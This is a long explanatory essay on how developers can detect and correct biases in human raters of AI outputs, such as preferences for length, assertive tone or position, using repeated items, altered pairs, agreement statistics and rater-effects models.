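In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) instead had people judge their own ratings labelled as someone else's. Morewedge describes the nine experiments in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants rated drivers for a ride-hailing service or homes on Airbnb. Each profile contained relevant details, such as a star rating, and something that should not have mattered. Drivers' profiles had a photograph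 that revealed their age, gender and attractiveness, and homes' profiles had a host's name that sounded white or Black. Participants then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings. The researchers told participants which feature might have biased the ratings and asked how much it had influenced them.

Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. An algorithm can exaggerate the patterns it learns, but that doesn't fully explain the result. In some versions, the researchers showed participants their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had made them, and participants still saw more bias in the ratings attributed to the algorithm. The result also held when participants could earn a cash bonus by matching the verdict of another participant who had seen the same ratings, and even for participants who belonged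 to the disadvantaged group.

Participants saw less bias in their own ratings than in those of an algorithm trained on them. They saw as much bias in other people's ratings as in the algorithm's, so suspicion of algorithms alone does not explain the result. They thought that legitimate features such as star ratings had influenced the algorithm and themselves equally. The tendency to see less bias in their own ratings was strongest in the people with the largest blind spots. The wording of the questions cannot easily explain the result for mislabelled ratings, because participants saw the same kind of summary and read about the same bias whether the ratings were labelled as theirs or an algorithm's.

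In the final experiment, participants saw their own ratings and could correct them. The researchers told some participants that the ratings came from an algorithm. These participants made more corrections, and their final ratings were less biased.

Raters can see more bias without seeing it more accurately. The cash bonus rewarded agreement with another participant, who could also have been wrong. Relabelling the ratings might raise the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate, and so lead an unbiased rater to correct for a nonexistent bias.

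### A mirror for raters

These experiments suggest that developers could show raters their own pattern of judgements as if it were someone else's. A developer could train a small reward model on one rater's labels for pairs of outputs that are about equally good but differ in length, then show the rater how often the model scores the longer output higher. The developer would name length as a possible bias, ask how much length affected the model's scores and let the rater revise the labels. This would not require deception, because the model would have learnt from the rater, and Celiktutan and colleagues found the same effect with real algorithms.

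A summary of a rater's labels shows a pattern that no single label contains. Morewedge told Advanced Science News (*How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, 2024) that seeing their decisions in aggregate helps people recognise bias, but that their wish to protect their self-image still gets in the way. Attributing the pattern to an algorithm is meant to remove this obstacle.

Someone still has to tell raters which feature to look for, as Celiktutan and colleagues did, because people who have to find a bias unaided often miss it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring experiment with 260 participants, about 60% did not notice that the algorithm advising them was biased. The same paper cites evidence that people are more likely to call out a bias when it goes against their own views. This is a problem for the mirror, because a model trained on a rater's labels will tend to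 share the rater's views.

It is also unclear whether the effect would carry over from ratings of drivers and hosts to ratings of AI outputs. Most people do not want race to influence their ratings, and Morewedge thinks they overlook its influence partly because the idea is threatening. Few raters would feel threatened to learn that they prefer long answers. They might admit this just as readily about themselves, in which case the procedure would add little. They might also defend the preference, whoever held it, on the grounds that longer answers are more thorough. And if the procedure produced less biased labels, a developer would still have to train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones to find out whether the outputs improved.

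### Warning raters about a bias

A simpler remedy is to describe the bias to raters and ask them to avoid it. The results from Pronin's students are discouraging, since most of them read about a bias they had probably just shown and decided it did not apply to them. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) uses a framework from the psychologists Wilson and Brekke to explain why awareness is not enough. To correct a bias, a person must also want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their response.

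A general warning can at most make raters aware of a bias and motivate them to correct it. Suppose a rater's preference for length adds 0.5 to the longer output in the choice model described earlier, so that it wins 62% of comparisons between equally good outputs. If the rater hears that people favour long answers and overcompensates by subtracting 1, the longer output will win only 38%, which is an equally large bias in the opposite direction.

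Workplace training has had similar problems. Yang and colleagues describe a programme at a large company that told employees their scores on a test of unconscious gender bias and taught them about stereotypes. The employees' attitudes improved, but they did not choose women more often as mentors or as top employees. Yang and colleagues also cite a video course that taught people to detect sexism in judgements. People who took it caught more of the sexist judgements but also wrongly flagged more of the others, so they were no better overall at telling the two apart.

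A warning could at least go to the raters who need it. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju propose asking online workers for their opinions on a topic and comparing these with the labels they give to statements about it. For example, a worker who opposes gun control might label neutral statements in favour of it as biased. The method relies on workers to report their opinions but not to recognise their biases. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues observe that biases in this kind of work go unnoticed unless someone specifically looks for them. They give that responsibility to the people who design rating tasks, and offer them a list of points to check.

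### Considering the opposite

Raters may do better with a specific instruction than with a general appeal to be unbiased. In 1984 the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies for and against the claim that it deters crime. People tend to find fault with studies that contradict their views. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second instruction reduced the bias more.

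A rater who follows this instruction is in effect imagining an altered pair. For example, a rater who agrees with an answer's political conclusion could ask whether they would accept an equally good argument for the other side. As with a real altered pair, this works only if the rater can change one feature, in this case mentally, while holding the rest constant. This is easy for the direction of a conclusion but harder for length, since few people can imagine how a 600-word answer would read at 200 words. A rater may also fail to think of a good case for the other side, which is one reason to have an AI system write it.

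### Feedback and training

Yang and colleagues tested whether people become fairer when they see their own bias as a number. They asked 459 online workers to judge 100 invented profiles, predicting either which people had high incomes or which borrowers were a high credit risk. The instructions told them to treat groups equally, which for the income task meant choosing the same proportion of white and non-white people. The researchers kept workers whose judgements favoured the advantaged group by at least three percentage points. Most of these workers had done the income task, and 99 completed the main experiment.

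About half the participants received only feedback on their choices. For example, one participant read that they had predicted high incomes for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of non-white people, and that closer figures would be fairer. The others also received guidance from an AI system, which estimated the criteria behind each participant's choices, worked out fairer criteria, and gave examples of people the participant should have judged differently. Each participant went through five rounds of feedback or guidance, judging 20 profiles after each round, and then judged a final 100.

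Many participants in both groups became fairer, but the guidance did not improve fairness significantly more than the figures alone. The guidance did make people think harder about what fairness required, which was sometimes uncomfortable. Of the 49 people who received it, eight accepted the system's standard and recognised a bias of their own, while nine became less sure what fairness meant. One participant who had believed their decisions were fair wrote that they had been "unknowingly making biased decisions".

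Every group in the experiment received feedback or guidance, so some of the improvement may be an artefact of how the researchers selected participants. Suppose a worker with no racial preference gives each person a one-in-five chance of being chosen. With 37 white and 63 non-white profiles, the gap between the selection rates for the two groups would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. More than a third of such workers would therefore pass the three-point threshold, and most of them would look fairer the next time even without feedback or guidance. Participants could also earn extra money for being accurate and fair. The procedure took 47 minutes on average, too short to show whether any improvement lasts.

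This kind of feedback also gives raters a target they can hit without judging better. A rater who learns that they chose the longer output 62% of the time could bring the figure down to 50% by switching 12 labels in every 100, without rereading anything. Some of those labels would have been right, and switching them would make them wrong. Developers who give raters such figures should therefore check whether the raters' labels are accurate as well as balanced.

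### Judging again after a delay

Finally, a developer can ask a rater to judge the same item twice, some time apart, and average the two scores. This reduces errors that change between occasions, such as those caused by a lapse of attention, but leaves the rater's stable biases unchanged. Suppose the stable biases of different raters vary around zero with variance 0.36, and the error that changes between occasions has variance 0.64. A single score then has an expected squared error of 1. Averaging two independent scores from the same rater reduces it to 0.68, while averaging scores from two different raters reduces it to 0.50, because their stable biases also partly cancel out.

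The delay matters because a rater who remembers the first score may repeat it. If the changing errors on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.84, and the second score brings half the benefit it would if those errors were uncorrelated.

A second look could help more if the bias came from haste. *Automating Automaticity* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants favoured their own group more when they were rushed. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices, and its bias was easier to detect than the bias in the choices themselves. But the unhurried participants had more time for their first judgement and did not have to overturn an earlier one.

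## Testing one rater with repeated and altered items

An investigator can find a bias that raters do not recognise by slipping test items into their ordinary work and comparing the answers. The simplest test repeats an item unchanged. A second reverses the order of the two outputs, and a third alters one feature, such as the tone. It makes sense to run them in that order, because a rater who contradicts themselves on identical items will also do so on altered ones, even if the alteration has no effect.

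### Repeating an item

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The 59% figure comes from only 29 comparisons and is not clearly above the 50% expected from random choices.

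Suppose a rater picks their usual favourite with probability p each time. On this simple model, two independent judgements of the same item agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.8, they agree 68% of the time, and one label in five goes against the rater's usual preference.

The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, but a test for bias also needs the weak ones. In the choice model described earlier, a bias of 0.5 raises the favoured output's share from 50% to 62% when the outputs are equally good, but only from 88% to 92% when the favoured output is better by 2. Bias therefore has the most effect on close comparisons, where raters are also least consistent.

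Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify an extremely erratic rater, but someone who makes the same choice 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88% on 20 repeated items.

The right remedy for an inconsistency depends on its cause. In PRISM, a public dataset of rated conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these, including the greeting mentioned earlier, gave the rater nothing to have a preference about. A developer can leave such items out. Another 14 had more than one reasonable interpretation, and clearer instructions could help with these. One rater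 gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness, such as a score of 47 for an output that only repeated the prompt.

Repeated items measure noise in a rater's choices, but they can't detect a constant bias, because a rater who always chooses the longer output will make the same choice each time. Repeats spread over several months might reveal a bias that changes over time, such as the one the rater-state hypothesis predicts.

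### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, the investigator shows a rater the same pair of outputs twice, swapping their positions the second time. A rater with a firm preference will choose the same output both times, while a rater who favours the first position will choose whichever output comes first. Noise can also lead a rater to choose the same position twice, but this should happen equally often for each position, so an imbalance is evidence of bias. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), for example, chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders in only 4.2%.

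Human raters seem less prone to position bias. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) placed outputs at random and found no preference for either position in nearly 3,000 comparisons. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), humans chose the second output almost exactly half the time, while all three AI models leaned towards it. An even split across a pool can still hide individual biases if some raters favour the first position and others the second. Randomising the order stops these biases from systematically helping any one kind of output, but they still add noise.

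### Building altered pairs

Ordinary comparisons cannot isolate a preference for a feature like length. The human raters in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer output 60.2% of the time, but the longer outputs also had different content, and some may have been better. An altered pair should change only the feature and keep the content the same.

The stated source is the easiest feature to alter because the text can stay the same. An investigator can label the same answer as a doctor's or a chatbot's. Seeing two identical texts side by side would reveal the test, so raters have to score them on separate occasions, or different raters have to see different labels. If the same rater scores both, the gap between the scores suggests bias only if it is larger than the gap between that rater's scores on unaltered repeats. The investigator also has to tell raters to judge only the text. Otherwise, a rater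 who cannot check the medical facts has a good reason to trust the answer labelled as a doctor's.

Tone is harder to alter without changing quality. Replacing "this may help" with "this will help" changes the claim, and if the evidence is uncertain, the cautious version is more accurate. Pairs that differ in tone should therefore use claims that are definitely true or definitely false. Length is harder still to alter, since cutting an answer usually removes information and padding it adds repetition.

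Researchers have developed some ways to control these side effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length roughly equal, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) leaves out pairs that differ greatly in length when testing AI judges for any bias other than length. But two answers of equal length can still differ in quality. An investigator can ask people who do not know the purpose of the test to list the claims in each version, then discard any pair whose lists differ. Other people can confirm that the intended feature changed.

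Rewriting may also make a text clumsier or more polished. To allow for this, the investigator can start half the pairs from an assertive original and half from a cautious one. If raters like or dislike rewritten text regardless of its tone, the effects on the two halves should roughly cancel out. The investigator can also check for this preference by including pairs in which the rewrite does not change the tone.

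Ghafouri and colleagues applied the same idea to the wording of prompts. People had scored the harmfulness of three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words, and in 47 of 281 cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The raters also never saw an identical request twice, so some of the gaps might have appeared without any change of wording.

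### Tone and judged accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of how tone affects judgements of AI outputs. The researchers first measured how different errors affect overall scores. One group of online workers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while another group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

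This result could mean that raters notice factual errors but don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. The second experiment supports the second explanation. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer assertively or cautiously and collected 1,500 outputs. Raters, who did not see the instructions, marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which raters and researchers each found factual errors.

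| Instruction to the model | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but raters marked errors in them less than a third as often. Anyone relying on the raters alone would have concluded that assertive outputs were more accurate.

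The models wrote new answers for each instruction, so these were not altered pairs. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. This made the researchers' own check essential, though they acknowledge that it was not strictly unbiased. They also combined several raters' marks by majority, which can hide an error that only one rater noticed, so individual raters may have caught more errors than the table shows.

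Asking raters about accuracy separately does not necessarily solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored these lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. A poor overall impression had apparently influenced their answers to the separate questions, as in the halo effect.

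### Length and expert preferences

Experts may also respond to length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare AI-written documents for 30 legal tasks. The researchers had told a model to write at three levels of quality, and the lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. But the higher-level document was also longer in 99.3% of those comparisons.

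To separate the two, 12 of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier comparisons. The researchers kept the "excellent" document in each pair and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the replacement would have about 1,400. The excellent documents won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% after it.

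Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original preference was linked to length with a simple model:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the advantage from being longer, and Q is the advantage from everything else that favours the excellent document. L is half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%).

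The estimate assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that only length changed. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model given more words may produce more useful analysis. Suppose better analysis in the replacements accounted for 10 points of the excellent documents' drop in the second round. Length would then explain half of the remaining 16.7-point drop, or 41% of the original advantage. The researchers therefore describe the 66% as associated with length, not as a length bias. To separate the effect of length from that of better analysis, someone would have to check whether the longer documents made additional sound legal points.

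The size of the difference in length seemed to matter less than which document was longer. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. A test that only compares small gaps with large ones could therefore miss a preference for longer documents.

### How many pairs a test needs

The 12 returning lawyers judged an average of 25 comparisons each, which is too few to measure most individual biases. Suppose a rater instead judges 200 pairs that differ only in tone and picks the assertive version 120 times. An unbiased rater would pick it 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. A count of 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above that average, and an unbiased rater would land at least that far from 100 only about once in 200 tests.

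If the rater picks the assertive version in 12 of 20 pairs, the rate is still 60%, but z is only 0.9. An unbiased rater would be at least that far from an even split about half the time, so the result doesn't establish a bias. With 20 pairs, a rater has to pick the assertive version 15 times to reach the usual 5% significance level. A rater who truly favours it 60% of the time will reach 15 in only about one test in eight. With 200 pairs, the investigator would detect the same preference about four times in five.

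Ten raters who judge 20 pairs each also provide 200 judgements. If they choose the assertive version 120 times, the investigator has good evidence of a bias in the pool, but does not know which raters have it. All ten might choose the assertive version 60% of the time, or five might choose it 70% of the time while the other five are unbiased. Twenty pairs each are too few to distinguish these cases. Testing each rater separately also creates false alarms. Even if all ten are unbiased, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will favour the same version, assertive or not, in 15 or more pairs.

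Giving the ten raters different pairs is better. If they all judge the same 20, and the rewrite accidentally improved a few of the assertive versions, the flaw will count ten times and look like a bias. Testing one rater properly is slow. If 5% of a rater's comparisons use pairs altered for tone, the rater has to make 4,000 comparisons to judge 200 of those pairs, and a second feature would need its own pairs.

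### What raters read before choosing

Even a large test cannot identify which individual judgements a bias changed, though records of how people read can sometimes help. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over it to read it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the software recorded which words they uncovered and for how long.

Raters often decided before finishing. They skipped words mostly near the ends of outputs, and skipped more in the output they rejected (about 22 words on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). Stopping early is reasonable if an output is already clearly worse. But if the decisive error is in the last paragraph and the rater never uncovered that paragraph, the investigator has reason to distrust the label. The investigator could test for this by putting the same factual error near the beginning of one version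 of an output and near the end of another, and checking whether raters penalise the late error less.

In 54% of comparisons, raters reread something, most often the output they went on to choose. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two outputs, which suggests that they found the choice difficult. Agreement doesn't show that raters are accurate, because raters who share a bias will also agree. The share of words that raters uncovered had no clear relationship with agreement, so a developer should not treat skimming alone as a sign of poor work.

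The method also changes the task. Some participants in the pilot study complained that using the mouse slowed them down, and people may read more or less carefully when they can see only a few words at a time.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer who finds inconsistent raters may want to drop them. This may remove error or a viewpoint, depending on why the raters were inconsistent. The choice can affect the results. In the harm ratings described earlier, for example, Ghafouri and colleagues reported a 13.19-point difference in scores and reversed majority verdicts on 18.6% of prompts.

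Filtering probably has a smaller effect than these figures suggest. The 13.19 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To measure the effect on verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Panels of consistent raters reversed the majority verdict of panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts together.

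The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because it did not use repeated items. It compared how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied among random sets of prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the ratings for *PluriHarms* and deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores to a mild and a serious request on the same theme. Someone who scores them 10 and 90 would look less consistent than someone who scores both 80, and would also have a lower average. This could explain some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness without any error by the permissive raters.

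Carelessness could produce a similar link. People who click at random will average about 50 and seem permissive if careful raters average more than that. The existing ratings do not show which explanation is right, because no rater scored the same prompt twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not remove a particular demographic group, though it could still remove a viewpoint. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm scores, but the demographic and psychological traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation, so people who share a permissive view of harm may have little else in common.

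Developers can also reduce noise without dropping anyone. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked participants how a robot should act in various scenes and gave more weight to those who answered the same 20 scenarios consistently. This keeps every rater but shifts the result towards the views of the consistent ones. Averaging each rater's repeated scores avoids that shift but yields fewer new labels. Before dropping permissive raters, a developer could show them some of the same prompts again. If their scores vary widely, dropping them would mostly remove noise. If they give the same low scores again, dropping them would remove a stable view that may or may not be a bias.

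## Comparing raters who judge alone

Showing a rater the same prompts again can reveal a consistently permissive view, but only other people's ratings can reveal that the view is unusual. When several people judge the same outputs separately, an investigator can see which outputs they disagree on and which raters are harsher than the rest. Because the raters don't see each other's answers, one rater's mistake cannot spread to the others, although they can still share a bias.

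### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who accept nearly every answer will usually agree, even if neither reads the answers. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance. If A is the share of items on which two raters agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers. They both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accept 10 that the other rejects, so they agree on 80% of the answers. But each rater accepts 80% overall, and two people accepting at random at that rate would agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

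Passonneau and Carpenter argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a high kappa is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate labels. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of items. If the two categories are equally common, their kappa is 0.64. If 95% of the items belong to one category, their kappa falls to 0.25, although they are just as accurate. (Passonneau and Carpenter give −0.05 for the second case because they use the raters' accuracy, 90%, as the rate of agreement instead of 82%.) Conversely, two raters who get every yes-or-no item wrong have a kappa of 1.

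Investigators can supplement agreement statistics with items of known quality. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people separately judge each AI-written continuation of a conversation. The study also mixed in paraphrases of the human scriptwriter's text and random lines. The raters scored the paraphrases highest and the random lines lowest, so they could at least tell good continuations from bad ones. These easy controls would not reveal a subtler bias, such as a preference for longer replies.

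### Estimating error rates and true labels together

A majority vote counts every rater equally, even though some are more accurate than others and some err mostly in one direction. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, but it works for any labels that several people have given to the same items.

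*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the method for AI annotators as two alternating steps. Suppose raters mark outputs as faulty or sound. The investigator starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. The first step uses the current guess to estimate how common faults are, how often each rater flags faulty outputs, and how often each rater flags sound ones. The second step uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is faulty. An output with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a faulty output and 0.3 of a sound one in the next round. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

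An example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows how the model can overrule a majority. Say that 20% of outputs are faulty, and that three raters have these habits:

| Rater | Flags faulty outputs | Flags sound outputs | Verdict on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Faulty |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Faulty |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Sound |

If the output is faulty, the probability of this combination is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.010. If it is sound, the probability is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.077. The output has only an 11% chance of being faulty, even though two of the three raters flagged it. This chance is low because faults are uncommon, the first two raters often flag sound outputs, and the third rarely misses a faulty one.

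The model can also learn from a biased rater. If someone flags almost everything, their flags mean little, but an output they accept is probably sound. However, a rater who flags 90% of outputs regardless of quality has no effect on the result.

Comparing raters who judge alone works well when they err in different ways. In a simulation with three raters per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports 88.7% accuracy for Dawid and Skene's model and 85.4% for majority voting. In a version where raters missed one category more often than they wrongly reported it, the model's advantage grew to 9 to 11 percentage points.

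Real raters may fit the model less well. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) applied it to the verdicts of five dentists who had looked for early tooth decay in thousands of X-rays. The dentists differed widely in how often they found decay, which the model allows for. But the model assumes that all decayed teeth are equally hard to spot, and it failed to reproduce the pattern of votes. Versions with a term for the difficulty of each item reproduced it better.

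### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Scores on a scale raise another problem, because one person's 5 may be another's 6. Rater-effects models, which researchers developed for marking exams, estimate this difference in severity. The most common one, the many-facet Rasch model, concerns the choice between two neighbouring scores, k and k − 1:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the added difficulty of reaching score k. An item is a criterion, such as accuracy or coherence, and outputs seldom score well on a difficult one. If an average rater is equally likely to give an output a 5 or a 6, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 6 over the 5 only 27% of the time.

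*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings from an early OpenAI study of human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 AI systems, human writers, and the first three sentences of each article. Agreement was modest. A version of kappa that gives credit for near misses ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

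On raw averages, an AI system called T5 did best among the 17. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback moved above both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute this to harsh raters having scored one of the two systems.

Severity alone may not explain the change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a rater who was equally harsh on every source should have lowered all the averages by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source because they could not get a joint version to work. Separate fits do not automatically share a scale. The researchers describe their results as a proof of concept.

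An investigator can add terms to the statistical model to test whether a rater's severity depends on what they are judging. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this for nine AI models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They placed the models on a scale derived from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine tended to rate comments as more hateful than the median human rater did. They also estimated how each model's severity changed with the group a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 changes were statistically significant. Every model, for example, rated comments targeting Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity would predict. A similar term could test whether human raters become more lenient when an answer is long or assertive.

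These differences from human raters are not necessarily errors. The model also cannot measure severity that the whole pool shares, for the same reason that preference labels cannot reveal a shared preference for length. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that standard versions assume a rater's severity stays constant over time, so they do not detect when a rater grows harsher from fatigue. Severity matters little for preference labels, because a harsh rater marks down both outputs.

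### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared bias

Two raters who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of yes-or-no questions. Two who are each right 40% of the time also agree on 52%, so the agreement rate doesn't show which pair is better. But the majority vote of five such raters is right 68% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, and 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

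Dawid and Skene's model has the same problem. If we swap the two true labels for every item in a solution, and swap each rater's successes and errors, the new solution predicts exactly the same votes. Han and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that raters do better than random guessing. This is usually reasonable across a whole dataset, but raters who beat chance overall can still do worse than chance on items where a bias favours the wrong label.

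Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 800 pairs the better answer is also the more assertive one, and each rater picks it 80% of the time. In the other 200 the better answer is the more hesitant one, and each rater picks it only 40% of the time. If the raters' errors are independent within each set, taking the majority vote of five raters raises overall accuracy from 72% to 82%, but lowers accuracy on those 200 pairs from 40% to 32%. The majority vote would therefore make the labels more biased towards assertive answers, even though more of them are correct.

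Asking more people to check a doubtful label can increase confidence in a wrong label if the checkers share a bias. Suppose checkers approve 80% of correct labels and 40% of incorrect ones. If a label starts with a 50% chance of being correct, three independent approvals raise that to 89%. But if the label favours a longer answer, and a shared preference for length makes checkers approve it 80% of the time whether or not it is correct, their approvals leave the chance at 50%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system that treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

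Their alternative keeps both explanations open, and can request a new label or a final ruling when another check would not distinguish them. In their experiments, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with a method that estimated correctness and bias separately. To use it, someone must first establish by other means how each bias affects the checkers. *CARE* (2026) tries to estimate output quality together with shared influences on AI judges, such as verbosity.

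Shared errors are common among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors were so similar that the panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Its majority was right 72% of the time, compared with an expected 94% if the errors had been independent. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Dawid and Skene's model did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

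### Recruiting raters with different biases

If half of a panel leans towards long answers and the other half leans equally towards short ones, their biases cancel out in the average. The difference between the two halves also reveals a bias that a uniform panel would have hidden. To recruit such a panel, a developer has to guess who has which bias. For example, a developer looking for a preference for length might add editors who are used to cutting text.

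Raters who seem different may still make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine AI judges came from seven companies, but the average correlation between errors was only slightly lower for models from different companies (0.39) than for models from the same one (0.44). Human raters appear more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on three sets of questions. But the majority of the same human pool defined the right answers, so any bias most of them shared would have counted as correct.

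*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) examines whether political groups judge differently. It uses ratings from Americans who marked whether they found YouTube comments on cable news videos offensive. The table shows agreement within each group and between that group and everyone else, using a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with other raters |
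|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Members of a party agreed with each other hardly more than with outsiders, and Republicans agreed with each other slightly less. A developer would still have good reasons to recruit equal numbers from each party, such as fair representation, but could not assume that this would balance the raters' biases.

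### Asking raters to predict other people's answers

People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, so considering how others would judge may help a rater spot it. A rater who prefers answer B but expects most people to choose A "because it sounds more confident" has identified a possible bias. Vicarious rating is a version of this in which raters answer on behalf of a group they do not belong to.

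Pandita and colleagues' raters also predicted what members of the other political groups would find offensive. Independents predicted Republicans' majority verdicts better than Democrats did, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.35 versus 0.25. Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents can stand in for the other two groups when money is short, and suggest recruiting slightly more Independents. But they also recommend including Democrats, because the other groups represented Democrats' views poorly.

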